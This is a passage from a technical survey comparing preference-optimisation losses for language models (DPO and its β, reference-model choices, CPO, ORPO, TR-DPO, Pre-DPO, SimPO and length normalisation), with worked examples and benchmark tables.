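Ranking accuracy keeps rising down the table, while the win rate peaks and then drops. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model nearly doubled its win rate while ranking fewer than half the pairs correctly. At β = 0.005, the Tülu model ranked 68% correctly but could no longer produce usable text. Ranking by the log-ratio instead, which is DPO's implied reward, was correct for 72% to 78% of pairs at every β in the table.

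With about 800 prompts, a win rate near 16% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the table can't be used to pinpoint the best β. It does suggest that the usual default of 0.1 is too large for these models, and that moving slightly past the best value can lower the win rate considerably.

Liu, Liu and Cohan looked for the cause in individual tokens. Lowering β left most token probabilities fairly close to the reference policy's but changed a small group drastically. Among frequent tokens, DPO suppressed the end-of-sequence token most. This token ends the answer, and models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer answers. For some tokens, the average log-probability fell by about 10, which divides the probability by about 22,000. A penalty on whole answers does little to prevent such large changes in single tokens.

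Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, take the opposite view, that wrong orders are worth correcting. They call a pair pessimistic when Δ_ref is negative. They object that DPO reduces such a pair's weight as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still has the order wrong. For example, with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_π = −1, the weight has already fallen to 0.12. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), which is zero for pessimistic pairs and unchanged for all others.

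They tested HyPO on base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families and reported an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. (From a DPO win rate of 15%, that would be a gain of about 6 points.) This is evidence that heavier weights on pessimistic pairs can help, but length complicates the explanation. For the worked pair, HyPO's formula gives a gap of −57 instead of 3, which raises the weight at β = 0.1 from 0.43 to 0.997, nearly all because the chosen answer is twice as long. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic even under a reference trained with SimPO, so many pairs are affected.

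*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses a larger correction, a smoothed version of max(0, γ − Δ_ref − Δr/β), where Δr is the reward difference and γ is the lead that the chosen answer should have. The sum Δ_ref + Δr/β is the log-probability difference under the optimal RLHF policy, so the correction is roughly the amount by which that difference falls short of γ. If 95% of raters prefer the chosen answer in the worked pair, the reward difference is about 3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would still give the chosen answer a log-probability about 30 nats below the rejected answer's, and with γ = 0 the correction would be about 30 nats.

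### CPO and ORPO

Other methods remove the reference, partly to save memory. DPO normally holds two models in memory and runs both on every pair. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, Liao and colleagues measured peak memory use of about 82% for DPO and 62% for SimPO, which has no reference. Training took nearly 8 hours with DPO and 6.2 with SimPO. The memory saving is less than half because the model being trained also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, and the frozen reference doesn't. A developer who computes the reference's log-probabilities in advance, as Lambert advises, can free the same memory without changing the loss.

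*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a reference-free loss, CPO, for machine translation. Its derivation starts from DPO and replaces the reference with a uniform distribution. Every answer then has the same reference probability, Δ_ref is zero, and the reference disappears from the formula. CPO adds a supervised term on the chosen answer:

L_CPO = −log σ( β · Δ_π ) − log π(y_w)

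The supervised term partly replaces the reference policy. The first term, like DPO's loss, can fall while both answers become less likely. The supervised term counteracts this by raising the chosen answer's probability at a constant rate, which keeps the policy near the distribution of preferred answers. A survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues lists other reference-free losses with such a term, including SLiC-HF and Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF), which extends the pairwise ranking to several answers.

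The supervised term does not replace the reference's correction for length. On the worked pair, the raw gap is −57 nats. At the average rates, the chosen answer leads by 2 nats over 50 tokens (50 × 0.04), but its other 50 tokens lower its total by 59. DPO subtracts the reference's gap of −60, which is also mostly due to length, leaving a gap of 3.

Without this subtraction, length largely determines how strongly a pair affects training. At β = 0.1, the first term of CPO gives the worked pair a weight of 0.997. If the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, the gap would be +57 and the weight 0.003. DPO's weights in the two cases are 0.43 and 0.57. This problem is probably milder in translation, where competing versions of a sentence tend to have similar lengths. On chat data, Liao and colleagues found that CPO's length-controlled win rate was 3 to 11 points lower than DPO's for all four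 models they trained.

*ORPO* (2024) goes further and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning, so that it needs neither a reference nor a separate SFT stage. In the notation of *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the loss is

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log( p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w)) ) − log( p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l)) ) )

where p(y) is again the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and λ sets the strength of the preference term. On the worked pair, p is 0.307 for the chosen answer and 0.295 for the rejected one. The difference in log-odds is 0.057, so the preference term is 0.665 · λ and the supervised term is 1.18. Averaging per token has removed most of the length effect, and the pair starts close to neutral, as it would in DPO.

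The loss uses odds instead of plain probabilities because it is combined with SFT. Suppressing rejected answers too hard can harm a model that has not yet adapted to the task, because those answers also contain ordinary, useful tokens. Gaps in log-odds are larger than gaps in log-probability (0.057 against 0.040 here), so the policy can reach a given loss with less separation between the answers. *ORPO* supports this argument with 50,000 simulated probability pairs, which show the difference in scale but not its effect on a trained model.

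### Removing the reference and changing nothing else

CPO and ORPO drop the reference but also add something else, so their results can't show what the reference contributes. Liu, Liu and Cohan ran a cleaner comparison on the Mistral model. They kept the Bradley–Terry loss and changed only the score, tuning β separately for each version.

One alternative uses the policy's log-probability alone, β · log π(y), which is CPO without the supervised term. This loss provably corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy's distribution, in place of the KL penalty. CPO's derivation, which assumes a uniform reference policy, leads to the same objective because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. The loss still pulls the policy toward a reference distribution, but one in which every string of tokens is equally likely,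 so it holds no information about fluent language.

The other alternative scores an answer by how likely it makes the prompt, p(x | y). By Bayes' theorem, this is the answer's probability given the prompt, divided by its probability without the prompt, times the prompt's own probability, which is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels. This amounts to DPO with a reference model that doesn't see the prompt. Liu, Liu and Cohan used the supervised model as that reference.

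| Score | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Average length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| Log-ratio (DPO) | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability alone | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Likelihood of the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

DPO had the highest win rate, while the version without any reference had the highest ranking accuracy and by far the longest answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the version without a reference needs a large β because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. At β = 100, the logistic curve is also so steep that a pair has almost full weight when its raw order is wrong and almost none when it is right. Pairs with the wrong raw order often have longer chosen answers, which may be one reason this model's answers were so long. The prompt-likelihood score avoids this problem because an answer's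 probability without the prompt also falls with each extra token. The model trained with that score gave answers nearly as short as DPO's.

This comparison shows that a plain log-probability is a poor score, at least on one model and one dataset. It isn't evidence against reference-free losses that correct for length or add a supervised term.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also revisited ORPO's reported lead over DPO. The DPO model in that comparison was Zephyr, trained with β = 0.1, which scores 13.42 on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO scored 14.7 under similar conditions. With β = 0.01, DPO scored 16.25, higher than ORPO. However, they took the ORPO score from the public leaderboard rather than retraining ORPO and tuning its settings, and both leads are close to the standard error. The result is weak evidence that DPO is better than ORPO, but it shows that leaving β untuned can change which method appears better.

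### Stronger references

If the reference sets the margins, a better model might set better ones. Liu, Liu and Cohan also tested this by training the same two policies with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct as references, which score 20.55 and 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best result for each pairing of policy and reference, with its β in brackets.

| Policy | Own supervised model | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
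|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

The Mistral policy gained 4 points with the Mistral reference and nothing with the much stronger Llama 3 reference. Tülu 2, which is built on Llama 2, ended up below its starting score with the Mistral reference and slightly above its DPO score with the Llama 3 reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy, perhaps through shared architecture or pre-training data. Only the Mistral policy's gain is clearly larger than sampling error, so the evidence for this rule is weak. The policy and reference apparently don't need to share a vocabulary. Tülu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens, but DPO only needs each model's total log-probability for the whole answer.

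The best β rose from about 0.01 to 1 in the two cases where the new reference helped. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, which is useful when the reference is the better model. The Mistral policy scored 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, so the gain may come largely from imitating the reference.

### References that move during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), which uses the policy to update the reference during training. A soft update sets the reference parameters after every step to α times the policy's parameters plus (1 − α) times the old reference's. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy every τ steps. The name comes from optimisation methods that limit each step to a region around the current solution.

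A hard update sets Δ_ref equal to the current Δ_π, which returns every gap to zero and every weight to 0.5. In the worked pair, Δ_ref would change from −60 to −57. If Δ_π rose by 3 nats between updates, the policy would find the two answers equally likely after twenty rounds, and at β = 0.1 the pair's weight would never fall below 0.43.

Gorbatovski and colleagues designed TR-DPO, which resets the reference during training, to counter a decline in the probability of chosen answers. During DPO training these answers often become less likely along with the rejected ones, and probability moves to answers outside the data. As the gap between chosen and rejected answers grows, the loss flattens and its curvature approaches zero. They suspect that this makes the decline hard to reverse and that resetting the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, DPO shifted probability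 to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO made those sequences less likely.

With Pythia 2.8B, soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, and hard updates worked well at τ = 512. With Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries, updating the reference policy during training raised win rates by 8.4% for DPO and 14.3% for IPO, as judged by GPT-4. In the general chat tests with Llama 3 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report gains of up to 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO.

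A moving reference lets the trained model move further from the original model, and so does a smaller β. Tuning β alone might therefore produce part of these gains, as the results of Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest. Gorbatovski and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. When they compared Pythia 2.8B models at equal KL divergence from the original supervised model, GPT-4 rated the versions with moving references higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The comparison used 150 provocative prompts, so the finding may not hold for ordinary ones. A moving reference also has the practical drawback that its log-probabilities can't be computed in advance.

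### A tuned model as the reference

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, keep the reference fixed but choose it differently. They first train the supervised model with DPO or SimPO. Then they train the original supervised model again on the same pairs, using DPO with the tuned model as the reference. The pairs therefore start the second run with unequal weights. If the first run had moved the worked pair's difference from −60 to −50, the pair would start the second run with a gap of −60 − (−50) = −10 and, at β = 0.1, a weight of 0.73. A pair whose difference fell by 5 nats in the first run would start at 0.38. The second run thus concentrates on pairs that the model was able to learn in the first, and gives less weight to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data.

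Pan and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method and tested four models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
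| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain is 2.5 points. Several of the eight gains are within sampling error, but Pre-DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons. On Arena-Hard, it scored higher in seven of the eight, with an average gain of 2.6 points.

Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so Pan and colleagues also compared it with DPO trained for two epochs. On the two Llama models, the longer DPO run scored 11.0 and 35.2, against 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement on those models. In a further test on Qwen2.5 3B, they split UltraFeedback into two halves. Using a reference trained on the same half as the policy raised the win rate from 11.6 to 13.9 for one half, but only from 13.9 to 14.1 for the other.

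In three of the four models, the best β was 5 to 40 times larger with a tuned DPO reference than with the supervised one. As with the stronger references that Liu, Liu and Cohan tried, keeping the trained model closer to the reference helps when the reference is better than the starting model.

### Mixing a reference with a reference-free loss

*AlphaDPO* (2024) builds an artificial reference out of three distributions:

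π̂_ref(y) ∝ U(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) )^α

U is a uniform distribution. When α = 0, the artificial reference is just U, so it cancels as in CPO, and the method reduces to a length-normalised loss with a constant target margin, as in SimPO. When α is positive, the artificial reference adds α times DPO's score gap to the margin. In the worked pair, α = 0.1 adds 0.3 before length normalisation.

The effect is nearly the opposite of DPO's. In DPO a pair loses weight as the policy improves on the reference, whereas in α-DPO the same improvement raises the margin, which keeps the weight higher for longer. *AlphaDPO* justifies this on the grounds that the reference is unreliable. If the policy has moved against a label, the label may be wrong, and the lower margin reduces that pair's influence.

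Liao and colleagues compared α-DPO with SimPO and DPO on four models, tuning each method within its recommended range. On AlpacaEval 2 with length control, α-DPO beat DPO by about 6 points on every model. It scored between 0.5 points below and 2.6 points above SimPO, so most of its lead over DPO may come from the parts it shares with SimPO. It was the slowest method they timed, taking about 10 hours compared with 6.2 for SimPO.

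Their own method, RMiPO, varies the margin without a second model. It compares each answer's log-probability with and without the prompt, the same quantity as in the prompt-likelihood score of Liu, Liu and Cohan, but computed with the policy itself. When this measure is clearly higher for the chosen answer, the margin shrinks; otherwise it stays at its maximum. RMiPO scored 0.8 to 6 points higher than SimPO on the four models, took 6.75 hours and used about as much memory. These are the developers' own results for a new method, but they suggest that a margin can adapt to each pair without running a reference model.

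## Length bias and length normalisation

The reference policy in DPO cancels most of the effect of answer length at the start of training, but models trained with DPO still tend to write longer answers than the ones they were trained on. Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss to prevent this.

### Why trained models write longer answers

Length bias comes partly from whoever judges the answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 judged 13-billion-parameter models against an older OpenAI model. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. Better models may write more, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. Stronger evidence comes from the AlpacaEval test in which one model's score rose sharply when it was told to give more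 detail.

The same preference for longer answers can enter the training data through the labels. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the Reddit summarisation data, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Training had a much larger effect when Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on both datasets and sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer ones.

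The loss itself can also favour length, because DPO's score is a sum over tokens. Suppose every token of both answers in the worked pair gains 0.02 nats relative to the reference. The chosen answer has 100 tokens and gains 2 nats, while the rejected answer has 50 and gains 1 nat. The gap rises by 1 nat, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

### What the sum over tokens does

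Write a_w and a_l for the average log-ratio per token of the chosen and rejected answers. The score gap then splits into two parts:

h = ½(|y_w| + |y_l|) · (a_w − a_l) + (|y_w| − |y_l|) · ½(a_w + a_l)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The first part measures how much more the policy has raised the chosen answer's tokens than the rejected one's. The second part is the length effect, which disappears when the answers are equally long or when the average log-ratios cancel. In the worked pair, a_w is +0.02 and a_l is −0.02, so the gap is 75 · 0.04 + 50 · 0 = 3. After the uniform gain of 0.02, it is 75 · 0.04 + 50 · 0.02 = 4.

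Whether a longer chosen answer lowers or raises the loss depends on whether token probabilities rise or fall. If the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the model can lower the loss by raising the probability of every token. If it is shorter, the model can do so by making all the text in its training data less likely, which is more dangerous.

An experiment by Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, fits this account. They used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B separately on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the "long" subset and always the shorter one in the "short" subset. The supervised model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Training on the "long" subset raised this average to 51.0,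 while training on the "short" subset lowered it to 40.6 and cut the score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit formatting instructions, from 37.2 to 6.0.

Lu and colleagues instead argue that a longer chosen answer gets an overestimated reward and so contributes more to the gradient. But DPO gives a pair less weight as its reward gap grows, so the overestimate alone would make the pair contribute less. The number of tokens is a more convincing explanation. In the worked pair, DPO pushes up the probability of 100 tokens and pushes down the probability of 50, with equal strength on each token. Nearly every token in a long answer is also an example of continuing instead of stopping, which is consistent with Liu, Liu and Cohan's finding that DPO suppresses the end-of-sequence token.

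Park and colleagues found another sign of length dependence in DPO's implied reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers generated by the trained policy. They attribute this to faulty extrapolation beyond the training data. However, part of the effect follows from how the reward is defined. When the policy generates the text, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length.

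Summing over tokens is consistent with DPO's derivation. At the theoretical optimum, the policy multiplies the reference probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor, whatever their lengths. The length effect arises when training stops short of that optimum, and removing it requires changing the objective or the score.

### An explicit length penalty

Park and colleagues change the objective. They subtract α|y| from the reward that the policy maximises, so each token costs α, and then repeat the derivation of DPO. The result, often called R-DPO, is

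L_R-DPO = −log σ( β · h + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The added term has a plus sign because the annotators' reward is now the policy's implied reward with the length cost added back. When the chosen answer is longer, the term increases the margin, so the pair has less weight in training. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the term adds 0.5 for the worked pair, which lowers the weight from 0.43 to 0.31. If the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, the weight would rise from 0.57 to 0.69.

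The term is constant during training, so it changes only how much each pair counts. It affects the optimal policy more than these weights suggest, because it multiplies every answer's probability by exp(−α|y|/β). With the same settings, 50 extra tokens divide an answer's probability by about 148. Halving β doubles the penalty in nats, so α needs retuning whenever β changes. The penalty is also the same for every token, including those in a proof or a program that needs to be long.

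Park and colleagues found that the penalty kept answers much closer in length to the supervised model's. When GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's chosen one, the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. They also compared penalised models trained at small β with plain DPO at β = 0.5, which produced answers of similar length. The penalised models did better by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. This shows that a penalty lets a developer use a small β without the usual growth in length. It doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on quality, because β also differed and the penalised models had moved further from the reference model.

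On the dialogue data, the length penalty also let the model keep improving for longer. Plain DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch and reached its best win rate at that point. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving for two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers early on and then fails to learn subtler features.

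### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, keeps DPO's objective but computes the gap from the same number of tokens in each answer. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and sums only those tokens' log-ratios for the longer answer. For the worked pair, it uses 50 of the chosen answer's 100 tokens, so the expected gap is 50 · 0.02 − (−1) = 2. A uniform gain of 0.02 per token leaves this gap unchanged.

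Sampling tokens adds noise. If log-ratios within the chosen answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the sampled gap varies by about 1 nat from one draw to the next. The tokens left out also contribute no gradient at that step. Averaging removes the length effect without this noise. Lu and colleagues also tried this, multiplying the difference between the average log-ratios by the mean length of the two answers, which is the first part of the split above. They prefer sampling because averaging hides the variation between tokens.

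SamPO prevented the collapse on the "short" subset, averaging 49.7 on the benchmarks against DPO's 40.6. That only matched the supervised model, so SamPO gained almost nothing on these benchmarks from training on pairs with shorter chosen answers. On all of UltraFeedback, SamPO averaged 52.8 and DPO 52.0.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results from the same paper in the form raw win rate / length-controlled win rate / average tokens. The length penalty is the R-DPO loss, which Lu and colleagues label "length-normed DPO" although it doesn't divide by length.

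| Method | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.1 / 10.0 / 262 | 22.6 / 22.9 / 421 |
| DPO | 10.7 / 15.0 / 372 | 23.3 / 23.2 / 422 |
| Length penalty | 7.5 / 13.4 / 250 | 24.0 / 27.4 / 377 |
| Scaled average | 9.2 / 14.5 / 283 | – |
| SamPO | 11.8 / 17.6 / 339 | 29.0 / 32.0 / 375 |
| SimPO | 5.2 / 7.8 / 336 | 26.8 / 31.3 / 375 |

On Tülu 2, DPO lengthened answers by 42%, and all the alternatives produced shorter answers than DPO. The length penalty and the scaled average cut length most but did not improve the length-controlled win rate. SamPO improved it by 2.6 points, with answers only 9% shorter than DPO's. Averaging and sampling both remove the length effect, so SamPO's lead over averaging must have another cause, perhaps chance or a regularising effect of the random sampling. On Llama 3, DPO did not change length or quality much, which suggests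 that its settings were too conservative for that model. Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across methods, so the table is weak evidence of how each method would perform when tuned.

They also trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 pairs and had professional annotators mark its answers as acceptable or not. Across reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, the annotators accepted an average of 70.0% of answers from the supervised model, 72.0% from the DPO model and 78.2% from the SamPO model. Because people judged the answers, GPT-4's biases as a judge can't explain the gain.

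### Length-normalised DPO

The simplest way to change the score is to divide each log-ratio by the answer's length:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

On the worked pair the gap becomes 0.02 − (−0.02) = 0.04 nats per token. At DPO's usual β of 0.1, the scaled gap would be only 0.004, and the loss would barely differ from its value before training. Developers therefore use a much larger β. With β = 5, the scaled gap is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. When both answers have the same length T, this loss is identical to DPO with β/T in place of β, so β = 5 corresponds to a DPO value of 0.1 for 50-token answers and 0.01 for 500-token ones. Normalisation therefore ties the model less closely to the reference on long answers.

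Length normalisation also changes which tokens the loss moves most. Before the common weight is applied, each token in the worked pair's chosen answer gets a push of 1/100, and each token in the rejected answer gets a push of 1/50. The two answers now have equal total influence, but each token counts for more in a shorter answer. A token in a five-token answer counts twenty times as much as a token in a 100-token answer.

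Normalisation does not make the optimal policy neutral towards length either. If a policy fits Bradley–Terry labels perfectly under this loss, its normalised log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant c that depends on the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( |y| · (r(y) − c) / β )

Length now multiplies the reward inside the exponential. If β = 5 and two answers both have rewards 0.1 above c, the loss raises the probability of a 50-token answer by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 and that of a 500-token answer by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The probabilities of long answers with rewards below c fall just as steeply. If annotators favour length, so that long answers mostly lie above c, the loss amplifies their preference. A real run stops well before this optimum, but the formula shows that dividing by length loses DPO's equivalence with RLHF without guaranteeing neutrality towards length.

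### SimPO

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, divides by length, drops the reference and adds a target margin:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ )

The worked pair has averages of −1.18 and −1.22, so the gap is again 0.04. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the argument of σ is 0.08 − 1 = −0.92, which gives a loss of about 1.26 and a weight of 0.72 for the pair. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.65 and the weight 0.48.

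Meng and colleagues argue that the score should match the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability. This closely describes beam search, which ranks candidate answers by that average. It describes sampling less well, because sampling picks one token at a time without comparing whole answers. Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2.

SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large language models to keep what they already know, and they found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) criticises SimPO for widening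 the margin between preferred and rejected responses without directly controlling the probability of either. It adds a term that restrains both log-probabilities and reports margins similar to SimPO's.

### Comparing margins across studies

Taking β out of the bracket shows what the margin means:

L_SimPO = −log σ( β · ( gap per token − γ/β ) )

The ratio γ/β is the lead, in nats per token, at which the loss falls to log 2 and the weight to 0.5. By itself, γ has no fixed meaning, because the same γ demands a smaller lead when β is larger. These are the settings that Meng and colleagues chose:

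| Model | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, new labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

Between the last two rows, γ more than doubles, but the required lead falls by almost half. Even at a fixed ratio, β sets how sharply the weight changes around the target. At a ratio of 0.3, the worked pair would have a weight of 0.63 with β = 2 and 0.93 with β = 10.

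A lead of 0.5 nats per token is demanding, because the chosen answer's typical token probability must be 1.65 times the rejected one's. If the chosen answer in the worked pair stayed at −1.18 per token, the rejected answer would have to fall from −1.22 to −1.68, or by 23 nats in total. DPO's gap would then be 26, and at β = 0.1 the pair's DPO weight would be 0.07, compared with 0.5 in SimPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) argues from the gradient that this sustained pressure drives the model towards extreme probabilities whether or not the chosen answer is factually grounded. The pressure declines smoothly past the target, although the paper's wording suggests that it stops there.

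### SimPO's results and ablations

Meng and colleagues trained four models. They put the two base models through supervised fine-tuning, then trained them on UltraFeedback's own answers. For the two instruction-tuned models, they had each model generate five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst as a pair. They tuned each loss separately. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results as raw win rate / length-controlled win rate / average length, with length in characters, as is usual for this benchmark.

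| Model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 12.5 / 15.1 / 1,477 | 12.8 / 17.4 / 1,335 | 20.8 / 21.5 / 1,868 |
| Mistral Instruct | 24.9 / 26.8 / 1,808 | 24.5 / 27.3 / 1,784 | 34.8 / 32.1 / 2,193 |
| Llama 3 Base | 15.5 / 18.2 / 1,585 | 14.4 / 17.6 / 1,529 | 20.3 / 22.0 / 1,795 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 37.9 / 40.3 / 1,883 | 37.8 / 41.1 / 1,854 | 40.5 / 44.7 / 1,825 |

SimPO's length-controlled scores are 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's, a gap several times the standard error of about 1 point. R-DPO produced the shortest answers on three of the models, but its length-controlled scores differ from DPO's by more than a point only on Mistral Base. SimPO did less well in a later test by Pan and colleagues, where it beat DPO on both base models but scored slightly lower on both instruction-tuned ones.

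The results don't show that length normalisation makes answers shorter. SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's on three models and 3% shorter on the fourth. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and take this as evidence that SimPO hardly exploits length. But in their figures for Mistral Instruct, the length-controlled rate is lower (32.1% against 34.8%). DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate on all four models, so this test can't distinguish the two losses.

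They then removed the normalisation and the margin one at a time:

| Version | Mistral Base: raw / length-controlled | Mistral Instruct: raw / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 20.8 / 21.5 | 34.8 / 32.1 |
| No margin (γ = 0) | 14.3 / 16.8 | 34.2 / 30.9 |
| No length normalisation | 13.2 / 11.9 | 19.7 / 19.1 |
| DPO, for comparison | 12.5 / 15.1 | 24.9 / 26.8 |

Normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO falls below DPO on both models in length-controlled win rate, and the text becomes long and repetitive. Extra length can't explain the whole drop. On Mistral Instruct, answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter without normalisation (2,067 characters against 2,193), but the score still fell by 13 points. The scale of the score may also contribute. With β = 2, the worked pair's unnormalised difference of −57 becomes −114, far into the region where a pair has either full weight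 or none. Unless Meng and colleagues lowered β for this version, the ablation changes the steepness of the loss function as well as its treatment of length.

The margin's contribution varies with its size. It accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on Mistral Base, where γ/β is 0.8, and 1.2 points of the 5.3-point lead on Mistral Instruct, where the ratio is 0.12. As γ increased, SimPO's score ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose at first and then fell.

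### Which loss Tülu 3 chose

A model can improve its chat win rate while getting worse at other tasks. On GSM8K, SimPO scored below the supervised model in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. On Llama 3 Instruct, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO in a later version of that setting, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%.

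*Tulu 3* (2024), a fully documented recipe for post-training open models, compared losses on an early supervised checkpoint, using UltraFeedback as the preference data. Each run's score was its average over a range of benchmarks, mostly testing knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
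| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.5) | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO (γ/β = 0.3) | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

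Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint, and the Tülu 3 researchers adopted it. They trained the final 8-billion-parameter model on about 271,000 pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 334,000, both for one epoch at β = 5. Liquid AI later also chose a length-normalised loss for LFM2.

The table is weak evidence for normalisation itself, because the normalised loss had six runs and plain DPO had only one. At the learning rate and number of epochs used for DPO, the normalised loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7, against DPO's 55.2. Cutting training from three epochs to one raised the normalised loss's score by 3.9 points, which is more than its final lead of 2.1 points over DPO, but the researchers did not try DPO for one epoch. A larger β, a lower learning rate and fewer epochs all helped, and each keeps the model closer to its starting point, which might have helped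 DPO too. *Tulu 3* gives no answer lengths for these runs, so we can't tell whether the normalised loss controlled verbosity.

### Very short answers and remaining bias

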